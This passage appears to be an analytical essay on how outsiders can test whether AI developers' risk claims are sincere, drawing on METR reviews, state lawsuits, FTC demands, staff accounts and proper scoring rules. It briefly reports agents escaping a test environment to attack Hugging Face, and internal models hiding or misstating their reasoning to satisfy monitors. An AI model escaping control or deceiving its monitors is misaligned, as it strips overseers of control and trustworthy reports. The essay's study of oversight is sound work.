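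Anthropic and METR also have older ties. Holden Karnofsky, who co-wrote the pilot report, previously helped run Open Philanthropy, a foundation that in 2022 recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the Alignment Research Center. METR was then part of the Center and later separated from it. A financial auditor would have to disclose such a connection, though it is not evidence of a bargain.

METR can answer that it was not paid for the September evaluation, that it publishes the terms of its access, and that it has criticised Anthropic's arguments in public. The criticism is the best answer, because a reviewer that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to be polite, which gives its complaints more weight than its praise. METR's statement in May that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate is therefore more informative than any of the five times it agreed with Anthropic.

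Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, thinks developers' claims about losing control of AI are still too imprecise for anyone to verify. She wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outsiders would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying, but they could judge its reasoning for themselves, so companies would find it harder to get away with hiring an overly friendly evaluator.

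Anthropic has moved towards giving reviewers more access. Earlier in 2026, a METR researcher spent weeks inside the company testing its monitoring software and found weaknesses in it (METR, 2026). An arrangement announced in October gives METR staff access close to that of an employee. METR had begun its October review before the announcement, without this access, and relied solely on the internal version of the August report.

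An embedded reviewer can find documents that nobody thought to send, and can hear how engineers talk about a risk when they are not drafting a report. Either could have helped at NASA, where the worried emails about Columbia never reached the managers who needed them. But a reviewer who works alongside the staff for months may come to share their assumptions, and will learn more that the company does not want published.

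The second problem has already appeared. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic and three other developers, METR could say that, apart from the exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic also shared extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

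That reason is plausible, because details of how Anthropic uses AI to do research would be useful to competitors, but a company with something to hide could give the same reason. METR negotiated some protection against this. It could say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It could also freely state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Readers of the November assessment therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the kind of question that Cotra thought they should be able to judge for themselves.

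## Subpoenas, lawsuits and staff accounts at OpenAI and other AI developers

Anthropic decided what METR could read and mostly decided what it could publish. Prosecutors, opposing lawyers and employees who talk to reporters can reveal material that a developer would rather keep private. OpenAI has drawn the most scrutiny of this kind. By October 2026 it faced around 80 US lawsuits over alleged harm to users or the public, according to an unofficial count in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026).

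So far these cases have produced many more allegations than findings. An allegation is what one side says it can prove, testimony is what a witness says under oath, and a finding is what a judge or jury decides after hearing both sides. News reports often fail to distinguish them, so a claim in a complaint can soon look like an established fact about what a company knew.

### What the states say OpenAI knew

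On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide, fed delusions, given dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they argue that these harms were foreseeable and that OpenAI misled people into thinking it tested ChatGPT adequately.

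*Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) describes one 73-page complaint. Arkansas alleges that OpenAI knew about ChatGPT's risks and still sold it as safe and suitable for teenagers. The state's attorney general, Tim Griffin, said the company had called ChatGPT safe "but they knew ChatGPT had significant risks and limitations".

Both halves of Griffin's sentence could be true of a sincere company. Carmakers know that people die in their cars and still call them safe, meaning safe enough for normal use. To show that OpenAI disbelieved an assurance, the states would need evidence about a particular statement. A good example would be an internal test in which the protections for teenagers failed, if the person who approved an advertisement praising those protections had seen the results beforehand.

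Florida, which sued in June, makes a more specific complaint about advertising. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) objects that advertisements show ChatGPT helping with healthcare and running a farm without disclosing that it can be wrong. The app tells users that ChatGPT can make mistakes, so OpenAI can't claim it didn't know, but it can reasonably say that it wasn't hiding the problem. Like the drug companies, OpenAI gave one audience a more cautious account than another.

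*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's response that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect". OpenAI had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and the states' allegations may all date from before then. The states doubt that the new version is any safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media has reported that some of its protections don't work as intended.

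This answer defends the current product and reveals little about what OpenAI believed earlier. The new protections don't establish what it believed either. US courts generally refuse to treat a later safety improvement as proof of earlier fault, partly because companies might otherwise hesitate to make improvements. Outsiders should be similarly careful, because a company can add a safeguard without having thought the old version unsafe.

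The complaints are themselves written to persuade. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and all eight are elected or politically appointed and may benefit from being seen to protect children. Idaho's lawyers accuse OpenAI of creating "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Florida's lawyers are more careful in one respect, saying that they plead OpenAI's public statements from personal knowledge and everything else "upon information and belief", the legal phrase for things a party believes but does not know first-hand. Their claim that OpenAI acted "despite knowing the danger" is in the second group.

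### Control of the models that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued over this on November 16. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and with constant oversight.

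This claim is more useful for judging sincerity than a general statement that ChatGPT is safe, because an investigator can check who was watching the agents and when. But the complaint attributes several states of mind to OpenAI, and they would have different implications for whether the company believed the assurance.

| What California alleges | What it would imply about the assurance of control, if true |
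|---|---|
| OpenAI knew its test models were dangerous | Little by itself, because a company can believe it has a dangerous model under control |
| It knowingly developed models without adequate safeguards and monitoring | Disbelief, if the people behind the assurance knew |
| It ignored signs that agents had escaped | Indifference or motivated belief |
| It missed those signs | Unfounded belief |

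California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs, which leaves open the most important question, whether OpenAI saw them. The state pleads all of its facts on information and belief, so it may not yet know the answer.

OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. If true, this is a decent defence against a charge of lying about that incident. But a company with constant oversight should have noticed hundreds of agents attacking another company for more than two days, so to argue that it sincerely believed in its oversight, OpenAI would have to concede that the oversight was poor. Anthropic was in a similar position after its own models broke into real systems during tests it thought were offline.

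Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, reports OpenAI's reply that it has improved safety since the summer. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the attack was one of 80 known incidents. That number could help establish what OpenAI believed, because it becomes harder to sincerely promise strict control as incidents accumulate. How much it helps depends on how many of the incidents OpenAI knew about when it gave its assurances, and on how serious they were.

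### Private writing and a public verdict

The most revealing private document to emerge so far is a diary in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote about making money. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, had sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over its shift away from its nonprofit origins, and Brockman had to read parts of the diary to the jury at the trial in spring 2026. Florida's complaint quotes two of the entries and dates the founders' plans to make a profit to as early as 2017. In one of the entries, Brockman considered switching to a for-profit company and added that "making the money for us sounds great and all".

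A private diary is unusually good evidence of what its writer believed, since the writer isn't trying to persuade anyone else, though it can still record a passing mood. Brockman's entries concern OpenAI's structure, so they are evidence about its promise to be free of financial pressure, but hardly any evidence about whether it believed its safety tests. They do make it more plausible that OpenAI's leaders had a motive to believe convenient things about their products.

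A jury rejected Musk's $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict does not mean that the diary was fake or taken out of context. It also does not clear OpenAI of misleading anyone about safety, because Musk was not suing over that. Florida still used the diary in the complaint it filed two weeks later.

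In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days. Helen Toner, a director who had voted to remove him, said on a podcast in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the dismissal concluded that it resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety.

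Toner was not under oath in her interview, and she had been in open conflict with Altman. The law firm based its conclusion on an investigation, but OpenAI published only a summary. Both accounts can be true, because a board can lose trust in someone who misdescribes safety processes even if it doesn't think any particular product is dangerous. If Toner is right, OpenAI's directors could have sincerely passed on false assurances, like the drug company spokesperson whose executives kept her uninformed.

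### Incident records next to advertisements

The FTC may be better placed than any of these plaintiffs to compare what developers said with what they knew, and it can act against a deceptive claim without proving insincerity. It opened an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on September 30, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

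On October 14 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are legally binding requests for evidence before any lawsuit. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said each demand is more than 50 pages long. The agency wants documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. It also plans to send demands to other AI organisations and to compel executives to testify.

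Neither set of documents is very informative alone. An incident log shows what some employees knew, and an advertisement shows what customers heard. With both, investigators can compare the dates and ask which of the people who approved the advertisement had already read the log. Psaty and Kronmal did something similar with Merck's trial data, but only years later and with documents from lawsuits.

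An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands on October 15 and declined to say more, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The demands are only weak evidence against either company's sincerity, because a demand for documents is neither an accusation nor a finding. The public may never see the results, since the law generally keeps material from such investigations confidential unless the agency uses it in a case, and companies often settle first.

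State investigators are asking for some of the same evidence. In June 2026, New York's attorney general served a subpoena on OpenAI on behalf of a coalition of 42 states. Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, says it covers advertising, how OpenAI keeps users engaged, and ChatGPT's sycophancy, its tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The sycophancy records could be particularly informative, because they should include dated figures if OpenAI measured how often ChatGPT agreed with users' delusions.

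### Who talks to reporters

Employees can describe what their colleagues believe without a lawsuit or subpoena. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on November 24 that many employees no longer believe their companies' most powerful internal models can be safely released. Her sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, said the models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it to satisfy human monitors.

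Some sources thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and other employees said they feared that executives would put profit before safety, and several thought their executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. The spokesperson also pointed out that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. Neither company disputed in its reply that employees are worried.

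These accounts do not directly contradict the low ratings in Anthropic's risk reports. The August report covered the company's summer models, while the Axios sources were talking in November about newer ones. An employee could think both that the summer models posed little risk and that the next ones should never be released. But if the company's next report covers those newer models and again rates the risk as low, readers should ask what happened to the objections.

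Employees' fear that executives will choose profit is weaker evidence than their statements about the models. An engineer who has watched a model hide its reasoning can report an observation that others could check, but can only guess at an executive's motives.

It is also difficult to tell how common these worries are, because a small group of dissenters and a majority could produce the same number of sources. Suppose the two companies have 6,000 employees between them. There would be 24 sources if 10% were seriously worried and 1 in 25 of those talked to a reporter, but also if 60% were worried and 1 in 150 of those talked.

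Employees who see no problem have little reason to call a reporter, which tends to make the workforce look more alarmed than it is. But worried employees also have strong reasons to keep quiet, because they could lose their jobs and many own shares whose value depends on the company's reputation. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents allowed it to threaten departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

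Sources may also have motives besides worry. Someone losing an internal argument might hope a news story will help. Saying that a company's secret models are frighteningly powerful also advertises them, which could benefit an employee with shares to sell. More than two dozen people are unlikely to have all had the same ulterior motive, but readers cannot examine the motives of any one anonymous source.

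The story became stronger as others repeated it. Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to* (2026), published two days later, describes the sources as "more than two dozen OpenAI and Anthropic employees", although Axios had said that some were outside the companies. Its subheading attributes the view that bosses are out of touch to 24 sources, while Axios attributed it only to "multiple" employees. The briefings about Columbia's wing similarly lost their caveats as they were repeated, but their message became more reassuring.

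A named employee who resigns gives stronger evidence, at least about their own beliefs. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly called for a pause in AI development. Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that Anthropic understood the stakes but was "locked in a race". Leaving a company that was about to sell shares to the public is expensive, and makes little sense for someone who thinks the danger is imaginary. Coxon's account of colleagues' beliefs is less certain, because people tend to talk most with those who share their worries.

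### Warnings that could pay

Coxon's account implies that developers mean their warnings, but some critics think the warnings are strategic. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes what the two companies stood to gain when their chief executives called their own models dangerous that September. The possible gains it lists include political influence before the midterm elections, a say in how governments control the technology, and a reputation for caution just before they sold shares. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, has dismissed calls for a slowdown as fearmongering from a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

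Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, argues that talk of existential risk diverts attention from harms that are already happening, such as the use of AI in weapons. This doesn't require anyone to be lying, because an executive can sincerely fear an AI catastrophe and still be relieved that reporters are asking about it instead of about hacking incidents or the environmental impact of data centres.

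Anthropic replied that it has been calling for regulation for several years. This is relevant because its message has stayed the same while its motives have changed, although a company can want rules that favour it at any stage. OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A pause costs a developer more than a speech does, since expensive staff and computers may sit idle while competitors catch up. But OpenAI also had other reasons to pause after the Hugging Face attack. For example, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced in August that the state had subpoenaed OpenAI over its lack of oversight.

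Other warnings are weaker evidence of sincerity because companies sacrifice less by making them. Altman praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for limits on AI development across the whole industry. Such limits would hurt OpenAI less than limits it adopted alone, because its competitors would also have to slow down, and the limits might even protect its lead. Warnings in share-sale documents are weaker evidence still. US law requires companies to list serious risks there, and doing so helps protect them if investors sue, so a company that privately dismissed the danger would print much the same text.

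The staff accounts help test whether executives were exaggerating the dangers for effect. If they were, employees who know the models should sound calmer than their leaders. The Axios sources sounded at least as alarmed, and some complained that executives did not take the risks seriously enough. Calm employees rarely talk to reporters, which weakens this evidence, but it still favours the view that the fear is mostly genuine. The choice of which dangers to emphasise and which remedies to support looks more strategic.

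Warnings may also be becoming legally riskier. Stan reports that Arkansas wants a court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work. A chief executive's statement that such models are dangerous could help a state argue for such an order. If plaintiffs can use a warning as an admission, a company that keeps issuing warnings is probably more sincere than one that warned when doing so carried no legal risk.

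However, the states are suing OpenAI mainly over its reassurances. A developer's lawyers now have reason to object when its executives call the technology safe and when they call it dangerous, so saying nothing may start to look like the best option. Outsiders would then lose even the ability to compare a company's warnings with its actions.

### How lawsuits select documents

Lawyers read a company's files for whatever will help their client. They search for words like "unsafe", choose the worst results and put them in a complaint or in front of a jury. The rest usually stays confidential, and a settlement can prevent anyone from seeing it.

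A list of shocking quotations can mislead, as an invented example shows. Two companies each have a million internal messages, of which 100 at the careful company and 1,000 at the reckless one sound damning when read alone. The careful company's 100 may come from people who were joking, angry or wrong. A complaint has room to quote only about 20 messages, so the two companies could face equally damaging complaints. As with the Columbia emails, a reader needs to know how often people wrote such things when nothing went wrong.

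The order of quotations can also mislead. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman overruled his safety team and compressed months of safety testing of the model GPT-4o into one week. It first quotes a warning from OpenAI's safety researchers that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and Altman's promise to do more. It then says that OpenAI "did not follow through" and instead rushed GPT-4o to market.

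OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, four days before Jan Leike, who had just resigned as a head of its safety research, posted that warning. The passage reads as if Altman heard this public warning, promised to act and then rushed the model out anyway, which the dates rule out. The warning still supports the allegation that OpenAI neglected safety before the launch, because Leike was describing a problem that had built up over years.

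The same complaint quotes OpenAI's later admission that GPT-4o had been "overly supportive but disingenuous". Statements against one's own interest are usually reliable, but this one shows what OpenAI believed when it made the admission, not what it believed at launch.

Plaintiffs also borrow from each other. Florida's lawyers took Brockman's diary entries from news coverage of Musk's trial and a board member's harsh description of Altman from a New Yorker article. An outsider who counts each complaint quoting the diary as new evidence will overestimate how much evidence there is, so it is better to trace each quotation to whoever first wrote or said it.

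Selection matters much less when a document gives the reason for a particular public statement. The paroxetine memo would be damaging however many innocent memos surrounded it, because it recorded a commercial motive for avoiding an unfavourable statement. Nothing comparable has yet emerged about an AI developer's risk estimate. An accused company also has its own complete files and can publish the surrounding messages if a quotation is unfair. Failure to do so is only weak evidence against the company, because lawyers often advise silence even when the full record would help.

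### What staff stop writing down

Employees who expect a lawsuit may phone a colleague instead of emailing, use messages that delete themselves, or copy in a lawyer so that the company can try to keep the exchange out of court as legal advice. In a 2024 antitrust ruling against Google, Judge Amit Mehta wrote that the company had trained employees for years to avoid terms such as "market share" and "dominance". Google also deleted many internal chats after 24 hours by default. AI companies' lawyers may now give similar advice about words like "dangerous".

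A clean record is less reassuring when fear of lawsuits makes companies careful about what they write down. Suppose that, before anyone worried about lawsuits, 20% of companies that believed their safety claims had a damaging memo in their files, as did 70% of those that doubted them. An investigator who searched thoroughly and found nothing could raise the probability that a company was sincere from 50% to about 73% (a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.30). If caution cuts those shares to 5% and 15%, finding nothing raises it only to about 53% (0.95 / 0.85). A damaging memo would still be almost as informative, with a ratio of 3 instead of 3.5 in favour of doubt, but far fewer companies would have one.

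Caution about putting concerns in writing can also make the technology more dangerous. Investigators could reconstruct what went wrong with the space shuttle Columbia because engineers had put their worries in emails. If an AI researcher mentions a similar worry only in conversation, a manager is free to forget it, and colleagues who were not in the room have no chance to agree.

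## Tests that outsiders could run on an AI developer's risk claims

Lawsuits usually reveal what a company believed only after someone has been hurt, and they reveal less once staff stop writing things down. An AI developer and its outside reviewers could instead agree on checks in advance. The table lists five such checks, and developers have tried parts of some of them.

| Test | Who runs it | Access needed |
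|---|---|---|
| Compare anonymous staff estimates with the published risk | An external reviewer | A full staff list and a private channel to staff |
| Check whether the published figure guides the developer's own decisions (a use test) | An auditor | Records of decisions on security, staffing and internal use, plus interviews |
| Score the developer's forecasts of warning events | A body that stores the forecasts and counts the events | Incident records |
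| Look for thresholds that the developer later loosened | Anyone | Dated copies of public documents |
| Find out who pays if the claim is wrong | Insurers, investors or a regulator | Insurance policies and customer contracts |

### Asking the technical staff

Feynman had shuttle engineers write down their estimates in a few minutes. A reviewer could do the same at an AI developer, but keep the answers anonymous, which Feynman's were not. The reviewer would draw a random sample from the full list of technical staff and ask each person to type a probability for the exact claim in the risk report. If the report says only that the risk is "low", each person would also type the probability they think "low" means. With 100 answers, the median for the whole technical staff would lie between the 40th and 61st lowest answers about 96% of the time.

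Many employees know little about the risk assessment, so a high median estimate among staff is not enough to show insincerity. The reviewer should therefore survey two groups separately, the people who made the estimate and the people who approved its wording. If the company publishes a risk of 1 in 10,000 and both groups privately put it at about 1 in 200, that is strong evidence of strategic confidence.

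The best-documented staff survey so far shows how a developer can get a reassuring answer, even without meaning to. Before its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely", which the form defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was 1 in 10,000.

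Five of the 16 at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic messaged those five to clarify, and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, although it received only summaries of the conversations. But a company that rechecks only the alarming answers won't catch mistakes in the reassuring ones. The form also told employees that Anthropic would use their answers to rule a higher danger level in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample, and either an option below 1% or a free choice of percentage.

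The survey also asked about the model's capabilities rather than the likelihood of a catastrophe. Among the safety policies that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares, only xAI's mentions surveying employees, and those questions are also about expected progress in AI. Anthropic could easily add a poll about risk, since its technical employees can already read the redacted parts of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6.

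An outsider's question has to cover the same models and period as the claim it tests. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. This doesn't contradict the company's "low" rating, which covers the models it had that summer. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), says anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". He may well be right, but a guess still shows what the person believes. If the guesses range from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000, a sincere report should include that range.

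A company could skew an anonymous poll of its employees by choosing the respondents or hinting that a bad result would hurt the share price. Alarmed employees could also exaggerate to force a change of policy. Anonymity is hard to protect if only six people worked on the estimate.

### Checking whether the figure guides decisions

Banking supervisors require banks to use their reported risk estimates in their own decisions, and an auditor could ask the same of an AI developer. The auditor would find it hard to tell which actions contradict a reported estimate. A developer can believe a model is unlikely to escape and still have its security team rehearse for it, just as a hospital holds fire drills without expecting a fire.

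Outsiders can compare a developer's published risk estimate with what it will pay to reduce that risk. Suppose a company publishes a 1 in 100,000 chance of an incident that would cost it $10 billion, and a $2 million monitoring system would halve that chance. At the published risk, the system saves an expected $50,000 and isn't worth buying. At a risk of 1 in 100, it saves an expected $50 million. The system breaks even at 1 in 2,500, so a company that buys it for the expected savings is acting as if the risk is at least that high. One purchase is weak evidence, because the company may have wanted to please customers or satisfy a regulator. But if most of its security budget makes sense only at a much higher risk than it publishes, the company should have to explain why.

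The auditor might also find that the figure affects no decisions, which would suggest indifference. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers on safety, gives some reason to expect this. According to the index, OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing a model only after "some period of broad internal use". Those tests cannot have informed the decision to start using it internally. The index also reports that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's safety advisers, and that xAI has no procedure linking a breached danger threshold to release decisions.

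A developer could pass the test just by attaching its risk figure to every memo. To make this harder, the auditor should choose which decisions to examine, include proposals that managers rejected, and ask the staff involved what persuaded them.

### Why a rare catastrophe cannot discipline a claim

Weather forecasters improve partly because someone scores their forecasts. A scoring rule sets a penalty based on the stated probability and the outcome. The rule is proper if forecasters expect the smallest penalty when they state the probability they believe.

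Some natural-looking scoring rules are not proper, meaning that a forecaster can expect a lower penalty by misreporting its belief. Suppose the outcome counts as 1 if a catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the penalty is the gap between the outcome and the forecast. A developer that believes the risk is 1 in 100 expects a penalty of 0.0198 if it says so (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.01), but only 0.01 if it says the risk is zero.

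The quadratic or Brier score fixes this by squaring the gap. If the developer believes the probability is p and states q, its expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on what the developer says, and the second is zero only if it states its true belief. Misreporting therefore costs (p − q)². The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't, so misreporting costs

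p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose the developer believes the risk of a catastrophe this year is 1 in 100 but publishes 1 in 100,000. The table shows the developer's penalties.

| Outcome | Brier, honest | Brier, misreported | Logarithmic, honest | Logarithmic, misreported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe (99% likely) | 0.0001 | almost 0 | 0.010 | 0.00001 |
| Catastrophe (1% likely) | 0.9801 | 0.99998 | 4.6 | 11.5 |
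| Expected penalty | 0.0099 | 0.0100 | 0.056 | 0.115 |

Understating the risk by a factor of 1,000 worsens the developer's expected score by 0.0001 under the Brier score and about 0.06 under the logarithmic score. If it had to pay $1 million per point, that would be about $100 or $59,000, which is trivial next to the benefit of reassuring customers. The developer would also expect to score better than an honest rival 99% of the time, and in the remaining 1% the harm would matter far more than its score.

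### Forecasting warning events instead

Outsiders could score a developer's forecasts of events that happen often enough for the scores to be informative. The developer might estimate the probability that one of its models will break into an outside system during the next six months, or that a safeguard will fail unnoticed for more than a week. It would register these estimates with an independent body beforehand. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar step for safety tests, in which auditors record the questions and the criteria for success before they know the results.

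Suppose a developer registers a 2% chance for each of 20 such events but privately believes the chance is 20%. The expected penalty for each false forecast is 0.032 under the Brier score and 0.30 under the logarithmic score. Over all 20, the logarithmic penalty is about 6, or 100 times the penalty for misreporting the chance of the catastrophe. If four of the events happen, as the developer privately expects, that result is about 390 times as likely if each event had a 20% chance as if each had a 2% chance. This assumes that the events are independent, which is optimistic because one faulty safeguard could cause several of them.

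A bad score shows that the forecasts were inaccurate, but a sincere, overconfident developer would also score badly, as the finance chiefs did. To test sincerity, the reviewer can compare the forecasts with the published catastrophe risk. Suppose the developer gives a 20% chance that a model will escape its controls this year, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000. If every catastrophe included in that risk starts with such an escape, the developer must think that at most 1 escape in 20,000 would end in disaster. It would then have to justify that figure, which it may be able to do.

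Outsiders could also compare a developer's forecasts with forecasts made outside the company. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey from May and June in which forecasters estimated the chance of a smaller-scale AI harm event, the financial losses from cybercrime and the chance that a major government would restrict the release of a model. A developer whose forecasts are always far more optimistic than those of such a panel may have better information or a motive to reassure. Scoring the forecasts against outcomes would gradually show which explanation is more plausible.

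A developer could game this test by choosing events that almost never happen, or by defining them so narrowly that nothing counts. More worryingly, developers find many of the incidents themselves, so a developer that wants a good score would benefit from not looking. Outsiders should therefore choose the events, and somebody with access to the developer's records should count them.

### Thresholds and pledges that change later

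The fourth test doesn't need the developer's cooperation. An outsider can save each version of a developer's danger thresholds with its date and compare any changes with the developer's test results at the time. If the developer loosens a threshold just before a model would have crossed it, that is evidence that the developer never regarded it as a real limit. An honest developer may also loosen a threshold after learning that it was badly chosen, but it should sometimes tighten thresholds for the same sort of reason.

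Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development on their own if their models came close to specified dangers. Anthropic replaced its pledge with a promise to consider pausing, depending partly on what competitors do. One reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

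This is evidence about the companies' promises more than about their risk estimates. A company can sincerely promise to pause and then change its mind when rivals catch up, and it can reasonably argue that stopping alone would give the lead to a less careful developer. But a developer that would continue past a danger threshold if its rivals did is no longer saying that the danger is unacceptable.

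In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. The institute points out that neither offered to go first or defined what would trigger a pause and who would decide. Endorsing a pause on those terms requires almost no sacrifice from a company, unlike OpenAI's later pause in its own training.

A company can defeat this test most easily by keeping its thresholds vague, because nobody can prove that it loosened a limit it never stated clearly. The index found that companies seldom give quantitative thresholds. Four of the nine companies (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) had not published a safety framework.

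The index also found large differences in disclosure. Only Anthropic published both its models' standing instructions and a description of how the models should behave. Five companies completed the institute's survey, but xAI, which had answered earlier surveys, did not. The reviewers thought reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match their companies' commercial behaviour or lobbying on legislation.

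These grades do not measure sincerity. The institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful, so a company that published convincing falsehoods would score well. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* adds that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and several of its reviewers share its concerns.

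Mistral, which received the lowest score, objected that the index penalises open models like its own. Anyone can download these models, and Mistral says its business customers can add whatever safety controls they need. It also argued that it is risky for a few companies to decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone. Mistral has a fair point about testing, since outsiders can examine an open model without permission. But this doesn't explain why Mistral published no safety framework, and outsiders can't learn from an open model how dangerous its developer thinks it is.

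### Who pays if the claim is wrong

A developer that believes its models are safe should be willing to bear much of the cost if they aren't. Suppose an insurer offers to cover up to $500 million of damage from a defined AI incident for $10 million a year. If the developer really thinks the chance of such an incident is 1 in 100,000, its expected loss is at most $5,000 a year, so the policy is a bad deal. If it thinks the chance is 1 in 20, its expected loss could be $25 million a year, and the policy looks cheap. A confident developer should therefore insure only very large losses and pay for smaller ones itself, unless its customers or lenders insist on more cover.

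The insurer's price is also evidence, especially if the insurer has seen confidential test results. A premium of $10 million for $500 million of cover suggests that the insurer thinks the chance of a full payout is below 2%, since the premium also has to cover its expenses and profit. But the price reflects the insurer's belief, which may differ from the developer's.

Anthropic made some information about its own insurance public in October 2026, when it filed the prospectus for its share sale. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports the company's warning that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. It also reports Anthropic's disclosures that insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement and that the company has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses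 without limit. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) quotes the company's warning that its current policies may not provide "sufficient coverage" for the "scale of harm".

This warning is about the size of the possible loss, not its likelihood, so it is consistent with Anthropic's "low" risk rating. For example, a 1 in 100,000 chance of $10 trillion in damage has an expected cost of only $100 million, but no insurer could pay the claim.

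Readers of the filing disagree about its tone. One insurance executive took its warning about AI catastrophe seriously enough to call it "a signal" (quoted in Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is "a signal"*). Nolan highlights that the company tells investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). If he is right, Anthropic could be understating its concern to investors, as the drug companies did to doctors.

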